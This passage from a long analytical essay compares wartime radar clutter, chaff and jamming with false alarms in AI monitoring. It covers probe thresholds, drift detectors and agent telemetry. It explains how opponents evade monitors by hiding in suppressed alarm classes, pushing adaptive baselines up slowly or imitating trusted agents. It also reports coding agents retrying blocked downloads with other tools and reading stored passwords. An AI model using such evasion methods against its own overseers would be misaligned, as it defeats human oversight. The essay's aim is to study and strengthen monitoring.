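M can be just as hard to estimate. The Navy's failure to turn back the evacuation force let more than 5,000 Japanese soldiers and sailors escape from Kiska and serve elsewhere, but it may also have spared the Allies a battle like the one on Attu. The garrison there had stayed and fought, and 549 Americans were killed and 1,148 wounded retaking the island. Most of the accidental deaths on Kiska happened because the Allies didn't realise the enemy had left, and cautious scouting might have prevented them even after the ships got away.

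These cases are also a poor guide to how often filters and quick judgements go wrong. People remember Opana because of what followed. If Tyler's successors had explained away 1,000 unidentified tracks and been right about 999 of them, historians would have written about the one they got wrong. The record of false alarms is skewed in the same way, because a captain who held his fire on a doubtful pip left little to investigate.

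Hindsight also affects the evidence. Before Lockard testified to the Army Pearl Harbor Board, a general asked him to keep his memories free of what had happened since. By then nearly three years had passed, and everyone in the room knew that the echo had come from the attacking Japanese planes.

Some misses are never discovered, so they are missing from the historical record. The earlier Chinese balloons would be among them if American intelligence agencies hadn't later identified the flights from other information. To measure how often a filter fails, someone has to identify each item in a random sample of what it removed. None of the three inquiries into Opana, for example, set out to count the tracks that officers had correctly ignored.

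## What changes when an opponent makes the clutter?

Rain falls the same way whatever filter a radar uses, so engineers can measure it and design for it. An enemy can study the filter and make clutter that gets through it, or find out what the operators ignore and hide among it. Both sides did this in the Second World War, using radio noise, decoys and strips of metal foil.

### Foil over Hamburg

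A strip of foil reflects a radar's pulses most strongly when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, used a wavelength of about 54 cm, so strips of about 27 cm reflected its pulses best. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* gives the best size as 10 inches by an eighth of an inch. The British called the foil "Window", and it is now called chaff.

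According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, both sides thought early on of dropping foil to clutter enemy radar, but each held back for fear that the other would copy it. *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a German wartime timetable, records a conference on countering foil in January 1942. A year later, a German test station suggested using the Doppler shift against it. But the first demonstration listed took place on 10 August 1943, more than two weeks after British bombers had dropped foil over Hamburg.

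Jack Furner, a Bomber Command navigator, describes that raid in the RAF Museum's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*. Each bomber dropped a bundle of foil every minute, and about 2,000 strips returned the same echo as a heavy bomber. The historian Alfred Price calculated that the force of more than 700 aircraft would have looked like 11,000, or about 16 echoes for each real bomber. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and gunners fired barrages instead of aiming at individual aircraft.

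The table uses Furner's figures, except for the size of the first force, which comes from HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. Furner puts each Hamburg raid at 700 to 800 aircraft.

| Raids | Aircraft lost | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|
| Average in mid-1943, before Window | | about 5% |
| Hamburg, 24/25 July 1943 | 12 of 791 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27/28 July | 17 | just over 2% |
| Hamburg, 29/30 July | 27 | about 3.5% |
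| Peenemünde, August | 40 of 600 | about 7% |
| Berlin, November 1943 to March 1944 | about 600 in 10,000 sorties | about 6% |

At the earlier loss rate of 5%, about 40 aircraft would have been lost on the first raid instead of 12. That difference is hard to attribute to luck, although the 5% is an average over targets with very different defences. The benefit was shrinking within a week, and losses were above the old average again in August.

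More than a year after Hamburg, an American wartime radar magazine, transcribed with later notes in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, still described German fire control as a major threat. *Storage Radar* (Page, 1949) therefore overstates Window's effect when it credits Window with the "complete neutralization" of German gun-aiming radar.

### The German replies

Foil can imitate the strength of a bomber's echo, but it slows almost at once and drifts with the wind. A device called Würzlaus used this difference in speed. It locked the Würzburg radar's transmitter to a small, steady oscillator, so that every pulse started in a known phase and the radar could detect the Doppler shift of a moving target. At the Würzburg's wavelength, a bomber closing at 200 mph shifts the echo by about 330 cycles a second. The US Navy found that foil drifts at about two thirds of the wind's speed,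 so a 30 mph wind blowing straight towards the radar would shift the foil's echo by only about 33 cycles a second.

A second device, Nürnberg, let the operator listen for the rapid variation that spinning propellers cause in an aircraft's echo. Echoes from foil lack this variation.

Both devices shortened the radar's range, so Allied specialists at first thought they were useless. But prisoners captured in Normandy said that German crews valued them, and nearly all the latest Würzburgs around Cherbourg had some of these modifications. This evidence suggests that the devices were worth having, but it doesn't show how often they found a bomber in the foil. According to the transcriber's notes, the display that crews used to aim in bearing and height also interfered with the Würzlaus picture, so the Germans changed the display's layout.

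Like moving-target indication, Würzlaus would have had trouble picking out a bomber flying across the beam, especially when the wind was blowing foil towards the radar. In the example above, the 200 mph bomber has a smaller Doppler shift than the foil once its course is within about six degrees of perpendicular to the line from the radar. Nürnberg should have helped in such cases, because propellers keep turning whichever way an aircraft flies.

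These devices probably don't explain why British losses rose again so quickly, since the Peenemünde raid came only about a week after the first Würzlaus demonstration. Furner attributes the rise to operators who learned to sort echoes by speed, and to fighter pilots who began to hunt more freely instead of following close instructions from the ground. This made the pilots less dependent on the radars that the foil had confused.

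Allied bombers then added Carpet, a transmitter that masked the Würzburg's echoes with noise, and the Germans spread their radars' frequencies over more than 100 megahertz instead of about 10. One American bomber group lost 2.55% of its aircraft to anti-aircraft fire in July 1944, when it set its jammers to fixed frequencies before take-off. In August its operators began tuning them to individual radars in flight, and the loss rate fell to 0.4%. The transcriber doubts that the comparison is valid because Germany's situation was changing so fast that summer.

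*Operation of Major Types of Radar*, the US Navy manual, describes echoes from Window foil as fluttering much faster than an aircraft's. The Japanese decoy "Kite", a reflector hung from a parachute or balloon, reportedly gave an echo much steadier than an aircraft's. An operator who had learned to dismiss only violently fluttering echoes would have taken it for an aircraft. Both decoys still fell behind the aircraft that dropped them, so plotting their movement was a safer test than judging their appearance.

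### Teaching the defenders what to ignore

False alarms can also lead defenders to ignore a real attack. In 1944 the RAF's jamming unit, No. 100 Group, flew false raids in which 24 aircraft, each dropping a bundle of foil every two seconds, looked like about 500. On the night of 17 August, one of these raids seemed to be heading for Kiel, and German night fighters took off in strength to meet it. The next night, real bombers flew much the same route to Bremen, and Furner says the defenders ignored them, thinking they were another false raid.

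The defenders' reasoning would have been sensible with natural clutter, because if a stretch of coast produced false echoes last night, an echo there tonight is more likely to be false too. But the British had arranged the first false alarm to lead the defenders to this conclusion. Furner gives a British account of what the German controllers were thinking, so the controllers' motive is less certain than the bombers' routes.

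The Channel Dash is a better-known story of this kind. On the night of 11 February 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in western France, and sailed home through the English Channel. The British expected a breakout but thought the ships would pass Dover in the dark. Three night patrols missed them because of equipment faults and bad luck, and British pilots identified them only late the next morning.

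Byford writes in *'Executive Fuller!'* that the Germans had raised their jamming of British coastal radar gradually over two weeks, so that operators got used to it. He adds that others called suspicious watch officers "scaremongers". The newsletter of RAF Boulmer, a radar station, also describes weak jamming that began in early February and slowly grew stronger. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* puts the build-up at only three days.

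Two accounts that draw on the official investigation and wartime records are less dramatic. McMurtrie (1946), in *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped*, summarises the Board of Inquiry, dates the jamming from about 9:20 a.m. on 12 February, and says that its significance went unrecognised for about two hours. The RAF's official history, on ibiblio, describes intermittent jamming of the Kent stations for about an hour that morning. Neither account of the jamming mentions a gradual build-up.

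The evidence therefore supports the two-hour delay well, but not the reason given for it. A build-up could have been too slow for the inquiry to notice, though the story of the scaremongers implies that some people did notice it. *About the Breslau Störsender* (2013) complicates the account further. It describes a German jammer that sent back five delayed copies of each British pulse, and says the jammer played a role in the operation. The copies would have appeared as a row of false targets, which is hard to mistake for ordinary interference. The National Archives' 1942 file *RDF jamming on 12th Feb* may hold better evidence.

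Jamming didn't hide everything. From 8:30 British radar plotted the German fighters circling above the ships, but the staff took them for an air-sea rescue. They didn't realise until about 10:20 that the circle was moving up the Channel at 20 to 25 knots, the speed of a ship. The Board of Inquiry thought the staff might have investigated these plots sooner if they had understood what the jamming meant.

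### How an enemy can lead a baseline

Whether or not the Germans raised their jamming gradually, the method could work against anyone who judges today's interference by the recent past. Take a station that keeps a running average and reports interference only when it exceeds k times that average. Each day the average moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest reading. An enemy who stays just below the limit pulls the average up, which raises the next day's limit. On day n, as a multiple of the original interference,

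limit = k × (1 + a(k − 1))^(n − 1)

With k = 2 and a = 1/8, the station would report a sudden tripling at once. Interference that rose gradually could reach 2.5 times its original level by the third day and nine times by the fourteenth without a report. The disagreement over whether the build-up took three days or two weeks matters because a longer build-up could have hidden much stronger jamming.

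Natural interference also drifts, but nothing keeps it just below the detection threshold day after day. An adaptive threshold can absorb a stationary target by accident, but an enemy who knows how fast the threshold adapts can deliberately increase the interference slowly enough for it to be absorbed. Comparing the current level with the level before the build-up would expose the rise, if someone had recorded the earlier level.

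### What the US Navy told its operators

The Navy wanted operators to expect jamming but to rule out ordinary causes first. If the interference pattern stayed the same wherever the antenna pointed, the fault was probably inside the radar set, although very strong jamming could have the same effect until the operator turned down the gain. Interference from the operator's own ship kept the same bearing relative to the bow when the ship turned. Other radars produced thin, tall blips that ran back and forth along the A scope. Operators called these blips "running rabbits".

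Wrongly blaming an opponent for clutter also wasted effort. By late summer 1944, the RAF was convinced that the Germans were jamming the older radar in its night fighters, and it retuned every set in No. 100 Group. The RAF Museum journal reports that this did no good, because the Germans had not been jamming it. Those sets were very sensitive to Window, so some of the interference may have come from the RAF's own foil.

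Once operators had recognised jamming, they were to report its bearing and character and keep the radar running. This advice has a physical basis. Jamming travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance R, while an echo travels both ways and falls with the fourth power. For a ship or aircraft carrying its own jammer,

echo strength / jamming strength ∝ 1 / R²

Halving the distance to a jamming ship makes its echo four times as strong relative to the jamming. The Navy expected a ship to show through its own jamming at between two and eight miles, but an operator who had switched off the radar would not see it. In tests, experienced operators found targets despite jamming several times as powerful as the jamming that defeated a novice.

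An opponent can defeat a radar by making its operator stop trusting it. Price, in the RAF Museum journal, gives an example from 1940, when the British jammed the radio beams that guided German bombers. German crews could usually still hear the beams. But they realized from the jamming that the British knew where the beams were, and most refused to fly along them over enemy territory for fear of night fighters.

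The Navy also told operators to keep searching in every direction, because jamming or foil might be meant to draw attention away from the real attack. Ships sailing together were to use radars on widely separated frequencies, because one jammer could cover only a narrow band. Against foil, operators were to use the shortest pulse, watch the upwind edge of the cloud for stragglers and look for gaps. If they had tracked an aircraft before it disappeared, they could use its speed to predict where it would reappear.

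The main tests for decoys were to plot the echo's course against the wind and to compare the echo on radars of different frequencies. The Navy admitted that a careful deception could go undetected for several minutes despite these tests, which might be long enough for the enemy.

Operators also had to avoid revealing what they could see. An American reconnaissance aircraft mapped the whole coverage of one Japanese radar by approaching it at different heights and from different directions. Each time the Japanese operator detected the aircraft, he stopped his beam on it, so the crew could measure where he had detected them. Japanese pilots also knew about gaps in American coverage, and often attacked at very low level, where air-search radars could not detect them at long range. According to the manual, an individual operator could do little about this except practise.

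### Error rates when the opponent can choose

A class of events that an AI monitoring pipeline ignores is also a place to hide if an opponent can read about it or guess it. The usual error rates do not measure this danger. If q is the share of threats that falls into each class of event, and m is the share of those threats that the monitor misses, then

overall miss rate = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + q₃m₃ + …

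A company can use past events to estimate what share of threats falls into each class of alarm and how often the monitor misses threats in that class. Suppose a suppression rule covers a class that contained 1% of past threats, and the monitor misses 2% of the threats outside it. The overall miss rate is about 3%, which looks acceptable. But an opponent can choose which class its threats fall into. If every new threat falls into the suppressed class, the monitor misses all of them, even though neither the rule nor the detector has changed. Against an opponent who can choose freely, the figure that matters is the highest miss rate in any class, and the average is a poor guide to it. Similarly, a radar's blind speed, at which its clutter filter removes a moving target, is a minor fault until a pilot knows the speed and can exploit it.

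Past error rates are still a fair guide to accidents, such as an agent leaking a password through a software fault, because nobody chooses where they happen. Against deliberate threats, keeping the rules secret may help for a while. The history of foil suggests that secrecy is weak protection in the long run, since Britain and Germany were each trying to keep the same idea from the other. A filter is more dependable when it relies on something an opponent cannot easily change. After the British learned to copy a bomber's echo with foil, the Germans could still find the bomber by its speed, because foil could not fly at 200 mph.

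## How do alarms in AI monitoring differ statistically from radar echoes?

People who monitor AI systems have no variable that separates harmless alarms from real ones as well as speed separated foil from aircraft on radar. Harmless AI agents now do many of the things that security software treats as signs of an attack.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, counts the detection rules that AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Counted by machine, rules against stealing passwords and other credentials made up 56.2% of the hits that led to a block, and rules against running suspicious commands made up another 28.8%.

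Most of the examples have an innocent explanation. An add-on for coding agents automated a web browser by decrypting its saved data, which password thieves also do. Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. The security software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to another Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that switching tools like this used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

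The company wrote one of the rules more than five years ago to catch malicious commands mildly disguised by a particular way of formatting text. Coding agents now format some of their commands similarly, so the company has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms. An attacker whose commands look like an agent's may now evade the rule too.

A change in normal usage can multiply a rule's alarms, which makes it tempting to loosen the rule. Suppose a rule matches one in 100,000 ordinary sessions. If coding agents grow to a fifth of all sessions and 1% of their sessions match, the rule will match about 200 sessions in 100,000, although neither the rule nor the attackers have changed. Exempting coding agents would bring back the old rate, but it would also exempt an attacker who works through a coding agent or imitates one.

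The percentages from Sophos are shares of all hits, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The company does not say how many agents it observed, and some of the activity may not have been harmless. Cursor, for example, tried to put a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, and the analysts could not confirm why. The analysts describe the overall change as not yet large.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

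Other false alarms come from chance. A drift detector compares recent data with a reference set and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five such detectors on census records over 30 simulated days of monitoring. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false.

The worst results came from the population stability index (PSI), a measure that banks use widely. It sorts records into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference:

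PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

With 50 records a day and the usual alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 records, about 12 with 150 and fewer than two with 200. This happened because small batches differ from the reference by chance. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about nine divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200.

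Three statistical tests in the same experiment raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, but one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few because it was insensitive. This test, which compares all the variables at once, never raised an alarm when Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shapes of two distributions, raised an alarm on 90% of the days with that drift. The paper also reports that a stricter threshold for repeated tests greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed counts are the same with and without it.

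These rates don't apply directly to AI logs, which look nothing like census records, but the effect of small batches still applies because it follows from the arithmetic. A team that compares 50 sessions a day from each agent with last month's sessions could get alarms every day from agents that have not changed.

### Five points of comparison

Radar engineers have measured clutter for decades, and some of it is as difficult statistically as anything in an AI log. The table compares the two fields on the properties that matter most for setting a threshold.

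| Question | Radar | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Does one variable separate threats from clutter? | Often. Radial speed separates most aircraft from land, with known gaps | None found so far. Harmless and hostile activity overlap on every candidate |
| How heavy is the background's tail? | Light for receiver noise and most rain, heavy for the sea seen in fine detail | Largely unknown for monitors in use |
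| Are events independent? | No. A strong sea echo can last for seconds | No. Steps in a session, and agents on the same model, share causes |
| Is the background stable? | It changes with the weather | It changes with users and tasks, and can jump when a developer updates the model |
| Are there real threats to test on? | Yes. Engineers can fly an aircraft over the clutter | Few. Most tests use staged attacks |

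### Heavy tails at sea

The tail of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. A threshold meant to produce few false alarms lies far out in the tail, where a mistake about the tail's shape matters most.

The standard model for clutter assumes that a patch of sea or rain contains many small reflectors. Their echoes add up at random, so the amplitude of the combined echo follows a Rayleigh distribution. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) explains that the power, which is the amplitude squared, then follows an exponential distribution. The original method for keeping the false alarm rate constant relied on this model.

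The Rayleigh model fails when a radar can resolve individual waves. Trunk (1976), in *Non-Rayleigh Sea Clutter*, traces this discovery to Goldstein, who published a photograph of a "spiky" A-scope display in 1951. Goldstein realised that a short pulse no longer covered enough sea for the reflectors to be evenly spread. A one-microsecond pulse covers about 150 metres of range and averages over many waves. In the late 1960s, the US Naval Research Laboratory's airborne radar used pulses of 0.02 microseconds, which cover about three metres. Its measurements departed from the model, and more so in rougher seas. Engineers had recommended finer resolution in 1945 to reduce clutter, but it made the remaining clutter harder to predict.

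Ward, Baker and Watts (1990), in *Maritime surveillance radar Part 1*, explained the spikes by separating two kinds of variation. Within a small patch of sea, the echo flickers from pulse to pulse as the simple model predicts. But the patch's average echo strength also rises and falls over several seconds as waves pass through it. If these averages follow a gamma distribution, which their measurements supported, the combined variation follows a K-distribution.

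An example shows how this produces a heavy tail. If echo power is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, a threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of the sea returns an average power of 10 and the rest almost nothing, so the overall mean is still 1. The threshold is now below the average in the bright patches, and echoes there cross it about 40% of the time. The overall false alarm rate rises to about 400 in 10,000, even though power within each patch is still exponentially distributed.

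The Weibull distribution is a more convenient model because one number, the shape k, controls its tail. The chance that the power exceeds a level S is

P = e^(−(S/s)^k)

where s is a scale that the engineer chooses to give the right mean. With k = 1 this is the exponential distribution, and a smaller k gives a heavier tail. The table compares three backgrounds with the same mean power of 1.

| Background | False alarms in 10,000 at a threshold of 9.2 | Threshold needed for 1 in 10,000 |
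|---|---|---|
| Exponential (k = 1) | 1 | 9.2 |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | about 38 | 18.8 |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | about 137 | 42.4 |

With a shape of 0.5, the threshold has to be about 4.6 times higher to bring false alarms back to the chosen rate. The radar then misses a target of power 40, even though that is more than four times the old threshold. An adaptive threshold does not solve this problem, because it is based on the mean of the surrounding clutter, which is the same in all three rows.

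The error grows as the engineer asks for fewer false alarms. A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in a million with exponential power, but more than 5,000 in a million with the Weibull background. The example is realistic because this Weibull has exactly the same tail as a K-distribution with a shape of 0.5, and *Maritime surveillance radar Part 2* (Watts, Baker and Ward, 1990) predicted shapes from about 5 to 0.5 for one maritime radar, depending on range and swell direction.

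A distribution that fits the data can still give wrong predictions. *Scattering statistics of rock outcrops* (2019), a study of sonar echoes from the seabed, lists the Weibull, log-normal and K-distributions among the models researchers have used for heavy tails, and gets a good fit from a mixture of two distributions. *Cell-Free Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) still lists the same three among the most widely used for radar. Trunk had helped to introduce the log-normal model for sea clutter, but he warned that sea clutter is not log-normal, because the model gave the right chance of detecting a target in only one case.

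### What is known about the scores of AI monitors

AI logs, like radar echoes from the sea, probably have heavy tails because they mix sources with different averages. A customer-service agent may open three files an hour, while an agent that reorganises archives may open 3,000. Each can be quite regular, but a threshold based on their combined average would mostly flag the archive agent. Separating the two groups would help, as long as nobody can move an agent into the busier group to hide what it does.

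It is hard to check whether the scores of working AI monitors have heavy tails, because no developer appears to have published the distribution of scores that a deployed monitor gives to harmless sessions. The closest evidence comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which reports an experiment on probes. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, and score each prompt for how likely it is to be harmful.

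They described the harmless scores by their mean and spread, and used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) tail to estimate how often the scores would cross a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After a model update, this estimate detected about 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A Gaussian therefore seems good enough for detecting a large change at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

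Shire and Kim set their thresholds on 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts, too few to reveal much about the far lower false alarm rates that a large service needs. With 5,000 prompts, about 50 scores lie above a 1% threshold, but a threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 would usually lie beyond every score in the sample, so its position would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. If the scores are assumed to be Gaussian, the threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Exponentially distributed scores with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed that threshold about 89 times in 10,000.

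Some AI monitors already assume that their scores are Gaussian. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combines five scores for an agent's behaviour, including its efficiency and safety, into one distance from normal. The alarm threshold comes from a chi-square distribution, which is correct if the five scores are Gaussian. With a target of about 1%, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed limits on each measurement. Shukla tested the method on simulated workflows with inserted anomalies, so the results show that it works on the simulation's background, but not how it would perform on one with heavier tails.

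### When one alarm brings others

Radar engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring several pulses to agree. This works well if the pulses are independent, but a spike from a wave can last through all of them. Watts and colleagues calculated the effect for a radar that reports a target when six out of ten pulses cross the threshold. In very spiky clutter, a target would have to be less than 3 decibels (about two times) stronger if the pulses were independent. With the actual dependence between pulses, it had to be 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger, so the dependence did far more harm than the clutter's heavy tail.

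It also makes false alarms look more like targets. Wartime operators had learned to treat a recurring blip as a real target. Ward and colleagues observed that sea spikes also tended to cross the threshold repeatedly in the same place on the display.

The same rule can filter out far fewer harmless sessions in an AI monitor if the alarms are dependent. A detector might have a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of an agent's work, and a reviewer might look only at sessions with alarms on at least six of ten steps. If the steps are independent, about three harmless sessions in a million reach the reviewer. If all ten steps trigger alarms together because of one harmless cause, such as an unusual file format, the figure is 5%, or 50,000 in a million. For example, one innocent task caused a whole run of alarms when Codex repeatedly tried to download Python.

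Independence causes a different problem when a single alarm is enough to flag a session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a false-alarm rate p at each step becomes

1 − (1 − p)^n

over n independent steps. A rate of 5% per step is about 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. If the steps always agree, it stays at 5%. A developer who reports only the rate per step has therefore left out most of what a reviewer needs to know, since the number of flagged sessions could be anywhere in that range or, if the alarms tend to fall on different steps, even higher.

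Regular cycles are another form of dependence. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) found that their earlier anomaly detector, which treated every reading as independent, could mistake a machine's normal oscillations for faults. Their new version also compares a suspicious reading with the usual range for that point in the cycle. They tested it on compressor vibrations, but the same problem could arise in AI monitoring. If an AI agent runs backups every night, a detector that doesn't account for the time of day could flag it every night.

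### A background that jumps

Rain can double the clutter in a few minutes without altering the radar's receiver. Updating an AI model can change both the background of harmless alarms and the instrument that measures it, because a probe reads the model's own activations.

Shire and Kim trained each probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in the next version of the model and changed nothing else. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million sessions a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day.

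AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. It is the chance that a random threat scores higher than a random harmless case. Because AUROC compares scores with one another and ignores the threshold, an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. If the harmless scores were Gaussian, a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce the jump in false alarms.

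Another update had the opposite effect and would be harder to notice. The false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe found also fell, from 74% to 37%. Reviewers would have seen a much shorter queue but not the additional harmful prompts the probe missed, much as a radar operator who turns the gain down too far sees less clutter but also loses real targets.

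Across 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from the first set of nine tests, most of which replaced a raw language model with a version trained to follow instructions. Most operators would not make such a large change without checking their monitors. In the second set of nine, which mainly updated models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The two sets also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

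Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, could also move the threshold, even when it is meant to make the model safer. After 25 short training steps on a general set of instructions, the false-alarm rate in the worst-affected layer of one model was 1.6 times its target. After the same number of steps on safety examples, it was 21 times the target.

Recalculating the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target. This is much easier than repairing a radar for heavy-tailed clutter, since the developer only has to run old prompts through the new model. Recalculating it from live traffic was less reliable. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, one method that Shire and Kim tested raised the threshold so far that the probe found only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

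Even without an update, a change of task can raise the false alarm rate. Gao set thresholds to allow false alarms in 10% of cases on one group of tasks for an AI agent, then applied them to different tasks of the same general kind. On the new tasks, three monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20% of cases. For the main monitor, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tries.

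### Too few threats to measure

In the 1950s, engineers flew a bomber over New England's ground clutter. Although the bomber was friendly, it was a real example of the target. People who monitor AI can stage attacks, but they often don't know whether a real attack would look the same.

Real examples can be rare in AI monitoring. OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions raised alarms of moderate severity, and many of these were attacks staged by the company itself. No real session raised an alarm at the highest level, which covers behaviour such as a model consistently scheming against its developers.

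That result could come from a monitor that works perfectly and has nothing to find, or from one that misses every serious case. Without known cases, nobody can calculate recall. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported. This is useful evidence because the reports did not come from the monitor, but employees can report only what they notice.

Harmless examples are far more common, but a strict threshold needs a great many of them. Gao gives the smallest number m of independent harmless cases that can support a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most a:

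m ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

where d is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a rate of 5% and a 5% chance of error, m is 59. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent cases, so the procedure correctly refused to set any threshold. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases and a rate of 0.001% about 300,000. A large service collects that many sessions in a day, but somebody would have to know that they were harmless, and thousands of sessions from the same few agents would not count as independent.

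### Candidates for an AI counterpart to Doppler shift

Radar uses Doppler shift to separate moving targets from clutter. AI monitoring might use three variables in a similar way to separate real threats from harmless alarms: the permissions an agent uses, its effects on the systems around it, and the model's internal activations.

The telemetry from Sophos offers some evidence on the first two. The old rule about text formatting checks only a command's appearance, which an attacker can change freely. A rule against decrypting saved passwords checks what the command does, and an attacker who wants the passwords cannot easily avoid that step. A command's effects are therefore a more robust signal than its appearance, but they did not separate attackers from coding agents, since harmless agents also decrypted browser data.

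The company has responded partly by changing what counts as a target. It expects to adjust some rules for agents it recognises as harmless, and to keep others as they are because the activity is risky whoever does it. An agent that reads stored passwords is then no longer clutter. This makes the rule more useful to a company that wants to limit what its agents can do, but an analyst still cannot tell from it whether an attack is under way.

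Permissions have a similar weakness. In one example, Claude Code listed the passwords stored on a computer while running with a setting that skips its usual permission requests. The setting allowed the agent to act without asking, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the list. Comparing the permissions an agent uses with those its task requires would be more informative, but would need a reliable record of the task. The telemetry includes neither such a record nor the recall of any rule.

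Monitors that read a model's activations have the strongest results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that checks activations after every token, or piece of text, for signs that the model is helping with hacking. They set it to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. It caught 93.1% of the harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. Running the classifier on an extra processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%.

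The result is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. The harmful sessions came from automated attacks and outside suppliers, so the classifier may have learned what staged attacks look like. A language model also decided which passages counted as harmful, and the classifier may have copied its mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, concludes that probes and language models used as classifiers still struggle with data unlike their training data.

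Gao tested activations on several problems. Adding them to a text-based monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% for detecting high-stakes requests, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Recall rose from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse a request. But activations added nothing useful in a test where an attacker had hidden instructions in the output of an agent's tools. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 in that test but detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

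A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few threats at a usable threshold, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. If 8% of harmless cases score above every threat, and every threat scores above the other 92%, AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms misses every threat. In Gao's test the two figures also measured different things, since AUROC covered single attempts at a task and the threshold applied to groups of up to ten.

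Activations differ from Doppler shift in a more basic way. Measuring speed gives a radar information that the strength of an echo does not contain. A model calculates its activations from the text it receives, so, as Gao shows, they cannot add any information about a threat that the text lacks. They can make the information in the text much easier to extract, which is probably why a small classifier did better than a large text monitor in the hacking test. But they cannot reveal that a user has stolen someone's account if the text contains no sign of it.

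How strongly any of these variables indicates a threat depends on the ratio of its recall to its false-alarm rate. For the hacking classifier, this is about 93% to 5%, or 19 to 1, if the same figures hold for whole sessions. A flagged session is then about 19 times as likely to be a threat as an average session. If one session in 100,000 is a real threat, about one flagged session in 5,400 will be. The ratio may be better on ordinary traffic, because the harmless sessions in the test were unusually difficult to classify.

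Combining three independent variables of this strength would work much better than using one. If a monitor raised an alarm only when all three indicated a threat, about 6% of its alarms would be real, and it would still detect about 81% of threats. A text monitor and an activation monitor are unlikely to be independent, because both depend on the same words. Records of permissions and system effects are better to combine with activations because they come from outside the model, but a harmless agent automating a browser could still trigger all three.

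## Do human reviewers still notice the rare real alarm?

Even a monitor that combined three strong, independent variables would send its reviewers far more harmless alarms than real ones. A reviewer who opens a real alarm still has to recognise it, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists began to study this kind of failure because of radar.

### Mackworth's clock

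During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, says that the radar observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* says that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating the problem in 1943. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, he wanted to find the best shift length.

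Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes a black pointer that moved around a blank face in short, equal steps for two hours. Now and then it moved twice the usual distance, and the observer had to respond.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

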